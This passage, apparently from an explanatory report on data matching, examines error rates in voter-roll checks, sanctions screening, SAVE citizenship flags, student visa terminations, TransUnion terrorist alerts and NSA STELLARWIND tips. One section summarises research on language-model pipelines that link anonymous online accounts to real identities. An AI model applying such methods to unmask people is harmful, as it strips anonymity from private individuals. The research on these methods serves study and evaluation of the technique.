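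Crosscheck advised states to cancel the earlier registration when the digits also matched. In the Iowa data, this would have prevented seven double votes and put 2,542 legitimate votes at risk, or more than 300 for each double vote. The software had identified these people correctly, but the rule for choosing which registration to cancel was bad because some states record the date when a person first registered and others the date of the last change. Someone who moves away and comes back may therefore be voting on the older registration.

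Indiana told its officials to cancel the earlier registration when a name and birth date matched. Applied to the Iowa pairs, this rule would also have blocked up to 3,154 votes by people who only shared a name and birth date with someone else, for a total of about 800 legitimate votes per double vote. These figures cover only the pairs for which both states had the digits, and the other 65% might differ. Goel and colleagues say the rule would still have blocked far more legitimate votes than double votes even if double voting were five to ten times as common.

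### Language models as record matchers

Older matching programs compare spellings. One common measure, for example, scores "Robert" and "Roberta" as 0.97 out of 1 but "Robert" and "Bob" as 0.50 (Dasanaike 2026, *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*). A language model can treat Bob as a form of Robert because of the text it was trained on, and it can also compare names in different alphabets.

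Smith and colleagues tested several language models on pairs from the sanctions database, along with the rule-based program that OpenSanctions, which runs the database, had been using. They ranked the programs by F1, which combines precision and sensitivity into one figure. The third and fourth columns of the table are calculated from their counts of right and wrong answers. The last column applies the same error rates to a set of pairs in which only 1% are true matches.

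| Method | F1 | True matches found | Different people or things wrongly matched | Precision if 1% of pairs match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "same" every time | 87% | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| Rule-based program | 91% | 99% | 62% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 98% | 99% | 13% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 99% | 4% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95% | 92% | 3% | 26% |

The F1 scores look high because 77% of the test pairs were true matches. A program that always answered "same" would get an F1 of 87%. A third of the pairs were automatic mergers, which are matches by definition. A bank that checks its customers against a sanctions list will find far fewer real matches among its candidate pairs, so its precision will be much lower than in the test.

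OpenSanctions had set a low threshold for the rule-based program so that it would miss almost no true matches, leaving analysts to reject the false ones. A higher threshold would still have let some false matches through. Pakistan's list of banned persons includes two men called Khalid Mehmood, one from Lahore and one from Attock, with different identity numbers and different fathers. The program gave the pair a score of 0.98, close to the maximum.

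The language models did better partly because Smith and colleagues told them to look for contradictions between the records. Smith and colleagues also told the models to answer "same" if they found none, which suits a test in which most pairs match. But half the records have five or fewer fields filled in, so the records of two different people with the same name may not contradict each other. The answers treated as correct were analysts' judgements. Most of the lists are also public, so some may have been in the models' training data.

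Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, tested similar models at the US Federal Reserve. On average the larger models produced 92% fewer false matches than the best spelling-based method and found 11% more of the true ones. The test covered only the names and street addresses of organisations. Allen and Hatfield left out people because sanctions lists contain so many transliterations of their names, which are a large part of why people are difficult to screen. GPT-4o wrote the near-matches for the test, so real misspellings and evasions might be harder to match.

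Language models add little when records are clean. Dasanaike searched among a million voters for people in North Carolina who had changed address between 2023 and 2025, using only name and birth year. His language-model method had an F1 of 97.5%, compared with 96.7% and 97.4% for two standard programs based on Fellegi and Sunter's model. The standard programs failed when names were in different alphabets or when the first name was in the surname field.

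### Finding the owner of an online account

Online accounts often have no name or birth date to compare, but their contents can be distinctive. In 2008 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov linked public profiles on the film site IMDb to supposedly anonymous ratings that Netflix had released. Their method compared the films, scores and dates in two accounts, and gave more weight to obscure films, just as a rare surname deserves more weight than a common one. It accepted a match only if the best candidate stood out clearly from the next best.

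Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated this attack on groups of 1,000 Netflix users. They took a few ratings from one user, blurred the scores and dates, and asked which of the 1,000 records the ratings came from. With eight ratings, the 2008 method and the language model GPT-5 were both right about 99% of the time. With two, the 2008 method was right 56% to 60% of the time, depending on how large a gap in dates it allowed, compared with 79% for GPT-5 and only 53% for Claude 4.5, whose results varied widely between runs.

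Other researchers compared writing styles. *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023) reports that these tests grew from 68 internet users in 2000 to 10,000 authors in 2011 and 100,000 bloggers in 2012. *Privacy in Social Media* (2018) describes a method that measured 1,188 features of each post, such as character frequency and capitalization. Its developers also tried it across two different blogs. Such features depend little on the topic, but writers can disguise their style or imitate someone else's.

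Phone records can be just as distinctive. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, cite a 2013 study in which four places and times were enough to single out 95% of people in a mobile phone data set. Someone who already knows where and when a person was on four occasions can therefore usually find that person's record easily.

Lermen and colleagues built a system that works on ordinary posts. A language model reads everything an account has written and summarises details about its owner, such as job, town and hobbies. A second program turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar people have similar lists, and picks out the nearest candidates. A language model then chooses the best candidate or none, and in most of the tests a stronger model checks the chosen pair and rates its confidence in the match. These steps resemble blocking,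 scoring and thresholding.

They tested it in three ways. In the first, they collected 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had posted the link on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. They removed links, names and other direct identifiers from the Hacker News accounts, then searched for each person's account among 89,000. In the second, they split each Reddit user's comments into two parts a year apart and tried to match the parts. In the third, they tried to match what people had written in Reddit's main film forum with what the same people had written in smaller ones. The table gives the system's sensitivity, which these researchers call recall, at the thresholds where 90% and 99% of its guesses were right.

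| Test | People sought | Candidates | Found at 90% precision | Found at 99% precision | 2008 method at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | 987 | 89,000 | 54% | 45% | 0.1% |
| Reddit, before and after a gap | 5,000 | 10,000 | 67% | 38% | 0.2% |
| Reddit film forums | 9,781 | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% | 0% |

The film result was low because half the users had only one film that they mentioned in both places. At 90% precision, the system found 3% of these users but 48% of those with ten or more such films. The figures for 99% precision are the least certain. In the LinkedIn test they depend on four or five wrong guesses among about 450, and Lermen and colleagues give 33% instead of 45% elsewhere in the paper.

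### Larger pools and missing people

Identifying someone gets harder as the pool of candidates grows, because each extra candidate could be a lookalike. In the LinkedIn test, Lermen and colleagues kept precision at 90% and varied the size of the pool. The system found 68% of people among 1,000 candidates, 63% among 10,000 and 55% among 89,000. The line they fitted to these results drops by about nine percentage points each time the pool grows tenfold. From it they estimated 45% for a million candidates and 27% for 100 million, though nobody has measured either figure.

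Sensitivity fell in this experiment because the researchers made the system more cautious as the pool grew. An agency that tested a system on 1,000 people and then used the same threshold on a million would instead get more wrong names. In the Daniel Harris example, doubling the airline's file from two million to four million passengers would reduce the chance that the booking was his from 46% to 30%.

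All these figures come from tests in which the true match was in the pool. In a real investigation, the owner of an anonymous account may have no LinkedIn profile, and the wanted man may never have flown. If there were only a 10% chance that Daniel Harris was in the airline's file, the chance that the booking was his would be about 8%. Dasanaike tested a mild version of this problem by removing the true match for one voter in five. His method's F1 fell from 97.5% to 96.1%, and those of the two standard programs fell by one and two points. But four in five voters still had a match, a far higher share than in a search for rare suspects.

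Lermen and colleagues went further and ran their system on 5,000 Reddit users who had no match in the pool. They add a term to the usual formula for precision, to count the wrong names given for people who are in the pool:

precision = π·s / (π·s + π·w + (1 − π)·g)

Here π is the share of the people sought who are in the pool, and w is the chance that the system names the wrong person when the right one is present. The false positive rate becomes g, the chance that the system names anyone when the right person is absent. By this calculation, even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, versions of the system without its final ranking step would find about 9% of the matches at 90% precision.

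This result is much weaker than it looks. When so few people have a match, 90% precision requires the system to name someone for no more than about one in a million of the people who have no match. A test on 5,000 people can't measure a rate that low, so the result must come from a threshold at which the system made no false guesses. Zero false guesses among 5,000 people is consistent with a true rate of up to about one in 1,700, which would put precision at 1.5%.

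The people in the tests were also unusual. Those in the LinkedIn test had once published their identity, so they probably revealed more in their posts than someone trying to hide would. Lermen and colleagues accept that this may exaggerate how many people the system can find, but they argue that there is no reason to expect a careful system to make more wrong guesses about ordinary users. That is plausible when the candidates are a broad sample of a website's users, but doubtful when an investigator has already narrowed the pool to people who resemble the target, such as the engineers at one company, because their summaries will have much more in common.

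Searches of the open web aren't limited to a fixed pool of candidates, but their results are harder to check. Lermen and colleagues gave a language model with web search the edited profiles of 338 Hacker News users, and it named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly. They then gave it interviews with 33 scientists whose names the publisher had withheld, and it suggested names for 11. The researchers had no list of the right answers, so they compared the transcripts with the scientists' published profiles and accepted nine of the 11. *AgentDoxx* (2026), a study of the same collection of interviews, found that repeated searches on one transcript could name different people, most often when the person had a common occupation, such as freelance 3D character artist. An investigator who searches only once would not see that disagreement.

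## Government data matches whose results were checked afterwards

Unlike researchers, who already know the right answers when they test a matching program, a government that matches real people has to check the results afterwards, by asking flagged people for documents or reading the record behind each flag. Officials and courts have done this for a few American programmes and found three types of error.

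In a wrong-person error, the software links a person to somebody else's record. In a stale-data error, the record belongs to the right person but is out of date, as when a file still lists a naturalised citizen as a foreigner. In an irrelevant-record error, the record is current and belongs to the right person but doesn't show what the agency thinks it shows. Comparing birth dates or identity numbers reduces only wrong-person errors.

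### How SAVE came to check voters

The largest of these programmes looks for noncitizens on American voter rolls. It uses SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements), a federal service that dates from 1987 and lets agencies check the immigration status of benefit applicants. According to Friedman and Orey (2026), in *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice*, election offices rarely used it before 2025 because it charged a fee for each query, handled one person at a time, required an immigration number that election offices seldom have, and held no data on citizens born in the United States.

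US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which runs SAVE, removed all these obstacles in 2025. It dropped the fee, let states upload thousands of records at once, and connected SAVE to Social Security and State Department databases. Election offices could now search by a full Social Security number or its last four digits. Using these numbers makes wrong-person errors much rarer than in Crosscheck, which compared only names and birth dates.

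The government's lawyer told the Supreme Court in September 2026 that the new version had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens, according to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). That is about 44 flags per 100,000 voters. The Texas Tribune earlier counted roughly 4,200 flags among about 35 million voters in seven states, or 12 per 100,000. A state's rate could be high because it has more noncitizens on its rolls or because more of its citizens have outdated federal records, and it's impossible to tell which from the number of flags.

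### What happened to 2,724 Texans

Texas did more than most states to follow up on the voters it flagged. In October 2025 the Texas Secretary of State announced that a check of the state's full list of more than 18 million voters had flagged 2,724 as potential noncitizens. The state sent the names to the counties, which wrote to the voters asking for proof of citizenship. State officials later reviewed the cases by hand with the Department of Public Safety, which issues driving licences.

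That September, the state announced that 578 of the flagged voters had shown they were citizens, 506 of them through passport information that the federal government added to SAVE after the Texas check (quoted in Raw Story's *Extreme errors plague red state's effort to smoke out noncitizen voters*, 2026). The state referred another 117 people to the attorney general.

| Result by September 2026 | Voters | Share of the list |
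|---|---|---|
| Citizen, shown by passport data added to SAVE later | 506 | 19% |
| Citizen, shown in some other way | 72 | 3% |
| Referred to the attorney general | 117 | 4% |
| Neither | 2,029 | 74% |
| Total | 2,724 | 100% |

The 578 citizens are 21% of the list, which is the share of flags now known to be wrong. They are only about 3 in every 100,000 Texas voters, which is the false positive rate. A critic can correctly cite the first figure and a defender the second, as with Hank Asher's list.

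Both figures are also minimums, because three-quarters of the cases have no reported outcome. If all the unresolved voters are noncitizens, 79% of the flags were right. If they are all citizens, only the 117 referrals could be right, so precision would be 4% and the false positive rate about 14 per 100,000.

The 117 referrals are not a count of all the noncitizens on the list. Texas had said it would refer people it found to be noncitizens who had voted, so the referrals wouldn't include someone who registered by mistake and never voted. A referral is also only the start of an investigation. *Texas and feds announce noncitizen voting charges against seven people* (Contreras, 2026) reported the referrals and the first few prosecutions.

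An audit in Utah allows a rough estimate of how many of Texas's flags were right. Friedman and Orey report that it covered more than two million voter records and found 27 noncitizens and 25 likely ones, together about 2.6 per 100,000 records. At that rate, Texas would have about 470 noncitizens on its rolls, and at most 17% of its flags would be right. The real share of correct flags is probably higher, because Texas has a much larger immigrant population than Utah.

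SAVE's false positive rate in Texas was between 70 and 300 times lower than the 1% rate of the example city's system. Government files record citizenship directly, whereas a system that looks for terrorists has to infer intentions from behaviour. But noncitizens are so rare on voter rolls that even SAVE's low rate could produce a list of mostly citizens. The Texas follow-up also did not measure SAVE's sensitivity, because the state investigated only the people SAVE had flagged.

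Most of the errors probably affect naturalised citizens, because SAVE is most likely to mistake a citizen for a foreigner when an old record lists the person as one. If a tenth of Texas voters were naturalised and they accounted for all 578 errors, the error rate among them would be about 32 per 100,000, ten times the average.

### Old records and unanswered letters

The 506 passport cases are stale-data errors. The government had issued passports to these people or held other passport records showing they were citizens, but the SAVE results Texas received did not use that information. The same search a few months later would have cleared them. The 21% error rate therefore applies to the version of SAVE that Texas used in autumn 2025, and a state that ran its list after the change should have had a somewhat lower rate.

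Texas already held proof of citizenship for some of the flagged voters. The Department of Public Safety requires this proof from people who register to vote while getting a licence, and keeps copies. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported in December that hundreds of the flagged voters had registered this way. Travis County, which includes Austin, asked the state to check its 97 flagged voters against the department's files. Eleven had already given proof, according to Votebeat's *Texas is cross-referencing its list of potential noncitizen voters* (2026). The number of citizens among the 97 could be higher, since a citizen who registered by post would have no proof in those files. All three voters SAVE flagged in Duval County were citizens.

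Christina Adkins, the state's elections director, told county officials why Texas hadn't made this check at the start. The Department of Public Safety itself uses SAVE, so her office expected the department's records to agree with the list. That was a reasonable worry, but the department also had copies of birth certificates and passports, which were independent of SAVE. Adkins also said that department staff would have had to look up each record by hand, leaving the counties less time before a federal deadline.

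In a letter to USCIS in April 2026, the Texas secretary of state, Jane Nelson, described other sources of confusion. Some state licence records listed the wrong citizenship. In other cases, people had stated on the registration form that they weren't citizens and a clerk had registered them anyway. According to The Texas Tribune, Nelson asked the agency to tell her office whenever it could confirm the citizenship of someone it had previously identified as a noncitizen. Her spokesperson said in July that the agency hadn't replied.

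The clerks' mistakes make SAVE's accuracy harder to score. If SAVE flags someone who told the truth on the form but was registered by accident, it has correctly identified a noncitizen but not a case of fraud.

Some counties had meanwhile removed flagged voters who didn't answer the letters. A missing answer is weak evidence of foreign citizenship, because citizens also move house, ignore official post or can't find their papers. If, hypothetically, 80% of noncitizens and 50% of wrongly flagged citizens failed to reply, noncitizens would be only 1.6 times as likely to be silent. On a list where half the people were noncitizens, silence would then raise the chance that a given person was one from 50% to 62%. A county would need to know the real percentages before treating silence as confirmation.

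In July 2026 the state told counties to reinstate voters whose licence records had confirmed their citizenship, The Texas Tribune reported. The review had taken about nine months.

### The estimate of one in five

The wider estimate comes from a December 2026 report by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank in Washington. Friedman and Orey, who work there, collected evidence from election offices with a grant from the MIT Election Lab. The report gives an error rate for four jurisdictions where the researchers had detailed data on what happened to flagged voters. News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026) gives that rate as 22% of the people flagged.

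*Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable* (Nissenbaum, 2026) reports that SAVE misidentified at least one in five American voters as noncitizens, but this figure refers to the voters SAVE flagged. One in five of the 65 million voters checked would be 13 million, but SAVE flagged fewer than 30,000 in total.

If 22% of all 28,635 flags were wrong, SAVE would have flagged about 6,300 citizens. The Washington Times (2026) also estimated that thousands of citizens were wrongly flagged, using figures that USCIS gave to Congress. But four jurisdictions are a small basis for a national estimate, and their records were unusually good. An office that investigates every flag will find more of its errors than one that sends a letter and waits, so a low error rate elsewhere could mean that offices there didn't investigate their flags.

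The centre concluded that SAVE works badly as the only test of citizenship but is useful as a first screen. Officials defend it mainly on the same grounds. Adkins told the counties that they couldn't cancel registrations without investigating because "no dataset is going to be 100% perfect." Nelson's successor, Robert Howden, said the state was taking great care with the data and adding further checks. Brian Broderick, who leads the USCIS division that oversees SAVE, acknowledged that its records aren't always current.

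The best evidence for this defence comes from Yavapai County, Arizona. Its Republican recorder, Michelle Burchill, ran the county's voters through SAVE, checked the flagged ones against other databases, and found 30 noncitizens. Votebeat reports that the search also confirmed the citizenship of hundreds of people who had never submitted the proof that Arizona requires for voting in state elections. SAVE therefore gave some citizens fuller voting rights, a benefit that a count of false flags does not include.

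In neighbouring Maricopa County, the recorder, Justin Heap, first reported 137 potential noncitizens and later sent prosecutors information about 207 voters. He didn't say whether his office had checked SAVE's results or where the extra names came from. *Texas, Arizona Officials Release New Findings about Noncitizen Voters* (Declare, 2026) reports a combined 125 cases of noncitizen voting that Texas and the Maricopa County attorney had identified or referred. If that total includes the 117 from Texas, only eight came from Maricopa.

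The defence works only if a flag leads to a check before anyone is accused or loses anything. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security announced that it had found about 2,500 noncitizen voters in Georgia. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Most noncitizen voters DHS found in Georgia were never voters at all* (2026), most of them had applied to register, and the state had put their applications on hold while it looked into their citizenship. Only about 150, or 6% of the number announced, had ever voted. Many of these people may well have been noncitizens, but even where SAVE was right about citizenship, the announced total included people whose applications the state had already stopped.

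### The courts and SAVE

Federal courts ruled on SAVE several times in 2026 without deciding how accurate it has to be. In June, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the new version because the way it combined and disclosed personal data broke federal privacy and administrative law. In July, another judge ordered the government to restore access for Florida, Ohio, Iowa and Indiana because of an earlier settlement. Neither ruling stopped Texas from investigating the people it had already flagged.

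An appeals court panel voted two to one against suspending Sooknanan's order, but on 25 September the Supreme Court suspended it while the case continues. Federal law forbids states to remove voters systematically in the 90 days before a federal election, but allows them to investigate individuals. The Supreme Court majority reasoned that the order kept the government from using SAVE for those individual inquiries. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, writing for the three dissenters, objected that the majority hadn't considered the possible harm. She pointed to the lower court's warning that states might cancel the registrations of recently naturalised citizens, the group in which stale-data errors are most likely.

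### Correct matches to dropped charges

Immigration officials made a different mistake with foreign students in the spring of 2025. Under what they called the Student Criminal Alien Initiative, they compared about 1.3 million student records with the National Crime Information Center, an FBI database that police use to look up wanted people and criminal histories. According to court testimony, the search produced about 16,000 matches, officials kept about 6,400 of them, and they sent about 3,000 names to the State Department, which can revoke visas.

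| Stage | People | Share of all student records |
|---|---|---|
| Student records searched | 1,300,000 | 100% |
| Matches in the police database | 16,000 | 1.2% |
| Matches that officials kept | 6,400 | 0.5% |
| Names sent to the State Department | 3,000 | 0.2% |

Officials discarded three-fifths of the first matches. This probably removed many wrong-person errors, since a name search of a large police database will also return records about other people. Removing the irrelevant records would also have required someone to read each entry.

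Akshar Patel, an information systems student in Texas, was one of the students whose official record the government ended. Schools and immigration officers use that record to show that a student may stay in the country. Police had stopped him for reckless driving in 2018, and prosecutors later dropped the charge. The match was correct and the database included the dismissal, but officials still treated the charge as a reason to end his status.

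Patel's name was on a spreadsheet of 734 students. A Homeland Security official replied within a day of receiving it, with an instruction to terminate all their student records. At a hearing in Washington in April 2025, Judge Ana Reyes said the speed suggested that nobody had reviewed the cases individually. At ten minutes a file, one clerk would have needed about three weeks to read all 734.

The records were far from what officials needed to meet the legal standard. Under the federal rule on criminal conduct, a student breaks the terms of a visa if convicted of a violent crime that carries a possible sentence of more than a year. Neither an arrest without a conviction nor a speeding ticket meets this standard. A search for people with any police record could therefore have a precision close to 100% at finding such people, but a very low precision at finding students who had broken the rule.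 Wernick and colleagues found the same ambiguity about what counts as a correct match in European passenger screening.

The testimony doesn't include how many of the 6,400 had convictions, let alone convictions for violence, so no one can calculate that second precision. After judges in many parts of the country had ordered the government to restore individual students' records, it announced on 25 April, without waiting for a count, that it would reinstate students' records generally while it wrote a new policy. Its screening of students' social media posts was a separate exercise.

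### Terrorist alerts based on a name

Private companies also match people against government lists. In 2002 TransUnion, one of the three big American credit reporting companies, began selling lenders an alert about customers whose names were on a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other people with whom Americans may not do business. The software compared only first and last names, although TransUnion also had birth dates.

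In an early lawsuit, Sandra Cortez, born in the 1940s, sued TransUnion for linking her to Sandra Cortes Quintero, a Colombian woman on the list who was born in 1971. In the Fellegi–Sunter model, the gap of more than 25 years between their birth dates would have counted heavily against the match. After Cortez won, TransUnion began requiring an exact name match and calling the result a "potential match", but it still didn't compare birth dates.

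Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car from a Nissan dealer in California in February 2011. The dealer ran a credit check, saw an alert and told him it couldn't sell to him because he was on a terrorist list. His wife bought the car instead. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people to whom TransUnion had sent a similar notice during seven months of that year, and the case reached the Supreme Court as *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021).

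Nobody at the Supreme Court defended the alerts as accurate. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion accepted that thousands of law-abiding Americans share a first and last name with someone on the list. Justice Clarence Thomas noted in dissent that TransUnion couldn't confirm that a single alert it had sold was correct. After nine years of sales, this is strong evidence that almost none of the alerts were correct, though it doesn't prove that all of them were wrong, because the company had no routine for checking.

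Suppose 2,000 American adults share a name with one person on the list. An exact match on the name flags all 2,000, and at most one flag can be right, so precision is at most 0.05%. If their birth dates are spread over about 50 years, each has about a one in 18,000 chance of sharing the listed person's date. Comparing birth dates as well would therefore leave, on average, about 0.1 false flags instead of about 2,000. This works only if the list gives a birth date, which some entries on such lists lack.

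The justices disagreed about which errors count as an injury. Over seven months, TransUnion had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of the 8,185 people to lenders or other businesses. The Court held, by five votes to four, that only those 1,853 could seek damages for the company's failure to keep accurate files. The alerts on the other 6,332 stayed in the company's records, and Kavanaugh compared them to a defamatory letter that its writer leaves in a desk drawer. Justice Elena Kagan replied in dissent that a company in the business of selling credit reports was quite likely to sell the others' reports too.

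The numbers from this lawsuit are available because thousands of people could sue together. Since the 2021 ruling, people whom a company has falsely flagged have little chance of bringing such a case in federal court if the flag has not yet reached anyone outside the company, so fewer of those errors will come to light.

### Address scores for immigration officers

The flags on voters, students and car buyers left records that someone could later check. Much less is public about ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification and Targeting for Enforcement), a tool that the data company Palantir built for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The technology news site 404 Media described its user guide in January 2026. ELITE shows possible deportation targets on a map, opens a file on each person and gives a confidence score for the person's address. Its address data come partly from the federal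 health department. An ICE officer testified in an Oregon case that officers use the map to choose areas where many likely targets live.

An address score of 90 means that the person probably lives at the address, but it doesn't measure whether ICE is allowed to deport them. Someone who has gained legal status could have a correct address and an outdated immigration file. The score could also be high because several databases list the same old address, which they may all have copied from one form. If the software has merged the records of two people with similar names, officers could go to the home of the wrong person.

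Neither ICE nor Palantir appears to have published an error rate for the scores. ICE could test them fairly easily, because officers learn something about an address each time they visit. It could group the visits by score and count how often the person lived there. If a score of 80 meant an 80% chance that the person lived at the address, about 200 of every 1,000 visits to addresses with that score would be to the wrong home. If 500 were, a score of 80 would correspond to only a 50% chance.

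When nobody answers the door, officers don't learn whether the address was wrong or the person was out, and leaving those visits out of the count could make the scores look better than they are. A count of targets found would also omit the current residents affected by a wrong address. Where officers use the map to choose a neighbourhood and then question people in the street, testing the addresses would miss the people they stop who were never on the map.

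## Official reviews of leads drawn from phone and travel data

ICE could test its address scores by tallying what officers find at the addresses. The FBI once ran a similar check on phone numbers and email addresses that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic eavesdropping agency, had linked to suspected terrorists. These leads came from STELLARWIND, a secret programme that President George W. Bush authorised on 4 October 2001. It let the NSA collect the content of some international calls and emails without a court order, along with phone and email metadata in bulk.

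In 2008 Congress ordered the inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of the agencies involved, to review the programme. The fullest account of what happened to the leads is the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department of Justice's Involvement with the President's Surveillance Program* (2009). It stayed secret until the U.S. Department of Justice (2015) gave The New York Times a censored copy during a lawsuit. That copy omits the number of leads, so the main results are known only as percentages.

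### How a phone call became an FBI lead

An NSA analyst started with a "seed", a number or address that the agency had reasonable grounds to think someone had used for communications about international terrorism. Software then listed every number in contact with the seed (one hop away), every number in contact with those (two hops), and so on. If every phone had contact with 40 others and no contacts overlapped, one seed would lead to 40 phones at one hop, 1,600 at two and 64,000 at three.

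The NSA allowed its analysts to follow chains of contacts up to three hops from a starting phone number, but according to a joint summary by the Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community (2009), the analysts decided that going beyond two wasn't useful. The starting numbers weren't always well founded. The NSA also compared a standing list of numbers with each day's new phone records. In January 2009, when a court was supervising the collection, the government admitted that the agency had never established grounds for suspicion for most of the numbers on that list.

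In the first months the NSA sent the FBI most of the American numbers in direct contact with a seed, as well as domestic numbers two and three hops away. The FBI called them "tippers". An analyst at headquarters looked each one up in FBI databases and sent it to the local field office. To protect the programme, the analyst told the office only that the information came from "an established and reliable source" and that agents could not use it in court.

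Headquarters marked about half the leads it sent to Detroit and Seattle as requiring action. From October 2003, these leads required a "threat assessment", in which agents searched government and commercial databases for the phone number, identified the subscriber and often interviewed that person. They usually found no link to terrorism and closed the lead. None of the agents interviewed by the inspector general's staff could remember opening an investigation because of a threat assessment.

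Some interviews in Seattle showed why a real terrorist's number could lead to innocent people. The calls had come from shops abroad that sold prepaid phone service, and the callers were often relatives who had no phone at home. A terrorist might well have used the same phone. One supervisor complained that he couldn't judge the leads because they didn't include who else had access to the foreign phone or how many calls it had made.

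The FBI could also link an American phone number to the wrong person. In one investigation, it used open sources to find a number it believed its suspect was using, and got emergency authority to tap the phone. The NSA began intercepting calls and traced the number's contacts, none of which were known terrorist numbers. Agents later established, partly by watching the suspect, that the suspect was not using the phone. The lack of known terrorist contacts was consistent with the FBI having the wrong number, but a careful terrorist's phone might also have shown none.

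The head of the FBI unit that handled the tips also worried about delay, because a phone can change hands between the call and the inquiry. He had headquarters demand subscribers' names from phone companies, and it sent more than 500 demands between July 2003 and November 2006.

Even after agents closed a lead without finding a link to terrorism, the FBI generally stored what field offices had reported about subscribers and sometimes about people they lived with. An officer who searched for one of those names years later could find it in a counterterrorism file. In 2005, half the leads went to ten field offices. Offices in areas with large Middle Eastern populations, such as Detroit, received many of them. People with family in the countries where the seeds were located were more likely to be a few calls away from one, so their false positive rate was probably higher than other people's.

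### One tip in 83

In January 2006 the FBI took a random sample of the tips it had received since the programme began, and about 30 analysts spent a week looking up what had happened to each. They called a tip "significant" if it had led the FBI to identify a terrorist, deport a suspected terrorist or recruit an informant who could report on terrorists, but not if it had only led to an investigation. A second analyst and the head of the unit had to approve every tip that the first analyst judged significant.

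| What happened to the tip | Share of the sample |
|---|---|
| Headquarters judged it unimportant and sent it to no one | 28% |
| A field office received it but reported no result | 22% |
| A field office reported a result that was not significant | about 49% |
| Significant | 1.2% |

The analysts counted the tips in the first two rows as not significant. The outcome of the 22% is unknown, so 1.2% is a minimum. If those tips were as productive as the ones with reported results, the figure would rise to about 1.7%.

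It isn't a measure of precision, however, because a tip about an innocent person who agreed to become an informant would count as significant, and a tip about a real terrorist whom the FBI failed to recognise would not. Some of the significant tips also concerned people the FBI was already investigating. An agent described one of these tips as "very beneficial", although the field office already had the information. Another indicated a connection between someone under preliminary investigation and a known terrorist, which led the field office to open a full investigation. The published part of the description mentions no deportation, informant or newly identified terrorist, so it is unclear how this tip met the study's definition of significant.

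An FBI analyst told the inspector general that the team had begun with a broader definition and narrowed it almost at once because they had to finish in a week. The broader definition would have given a higher percentage from the same tips.

The FBI then applied the same definition to every email address that the NSA had sent it from August 2004 to January 2006 and found no significant tips. The study noted that many of the investigations were still open and that some of the tips had only just reached the field offices. The result is also hard to compare with the sample's 1.2% without knowing the number of tips. If 1.2% of email tips were significant, the chance of finding none would be about 30% among 100 tips and about 3% among 300.

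Some press reports describe these studies differently from the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General. Techdirt's *NSA's Stellar Wind Program Was Almost Completely Useless* describes the sample as covering tips from 2001 to 2004, and the later study as covering leads from warrantless wiretapping. According to the Inspector General, the sample ran to December 2005 and the later study covered leads from email metadata. The evidence on wiretaps is less formal. The FBI's general counsel, Valerie Caproni, looked for intercepted calls and emails that had helped an investigation and found "a couple". There were few leads from wiretaps, and the FBI already had court-approved surveillance of many of the people involved.

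### Why the agencies defended it

The inspector general concluded that the programme had value in some investigations but played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work. FBI leaders nevertheless told Congress it was valuable, partly because of the study that found 1.2%. The FBI's director, Robert Mueller, said he wouldn't dismiss a programme because of its hit rate, and that after September 11 the FBI's policy was to follow every lead.

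Mueller had a point, because a low percentage of significant tips can be worth the effort when a target is dangerous enough. Headquarters sent field offices about 60 tips for each significant one. If each took an agent a day, that would be three months' work for one agent, which is worthwhile if it finds an unknown terrorist. But not every significant tip identified an unknown terrorist. Members of the FBI team at the NSA said that tips had revealed people the bureau didn't know about, but couldn't name a case. An FBI lawyer who reviewed applications for court-approved wiretaps said that when a number in an application also appeared in a STELLARWIND report, the FBI nearly always knew about the number already.

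A number that was already known could still be useful if the NSA had found a new foreign contact for it. Agents often complained that headquarters was sending back their own information. One analyst replied that the agents couldn't see the new part because it was secret.

Claimed successes were equally hard to check. The NSA suggested one investigation as an example of the programme's achievements, and FBI briefing papers called the programme's tip "instrumental" in making the suspect the subject of a full investigation. But when the inspector general asked the FBI's Counterterrorism Division about the case, the division replied that none of the programme's reporting had played a part.

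Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA when the programme began, told a Senate hearing that it would almost certainly have identified and located the hijackers al-Hazmi and al-Mihdhar if it had existed before the attacks. The FBI was already looking for both men, so this is mainly an argument for tracing known suspects. Hayden also believed that the programme had helped to show that there were fewer terrorists in the United States than officials had feared.

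That second argument works only if the programme would have found any terrorists who were there. Suppose it had a 50% chance of detecting a particular terrorist cell. Finding nothing would then halve the odds that the cell existed. If the chance was 5%, the odds would fall by only a twentieth. Nobody had measured this chance. The argument also makes the programme hard to judge, since finding terrorists and finding none would both count in its favour. In a briefing document, the FBI went further and counted as successes plots that it said had never formed because its investigations were disruptive.

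The NSA's own inspector general reviewed the same programme and reported a much more favourable figure. The review examined a random sample of the American numbers and addresses whose content the NSA was intercepting, and concluded with 95% confidence that at least 95% of them had a link to al-Qaeda, its associates or another international terrorist threat. Analysts had chosen these numbers for wiretapping, and the reviewers checked whether the choices met the president's criteria. The FBI's percentage doesn't contradict this one, because the FBI had asked what came of the much larger group of numbers found by tracing contacts.

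The Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community found that only the FBI had systematically tracked how it used the programme's reports. CIA officials said the reports were rarely the sole basis for a success but often played a supporting role. They had no records to check this against.

### How Europe matches its air passengers

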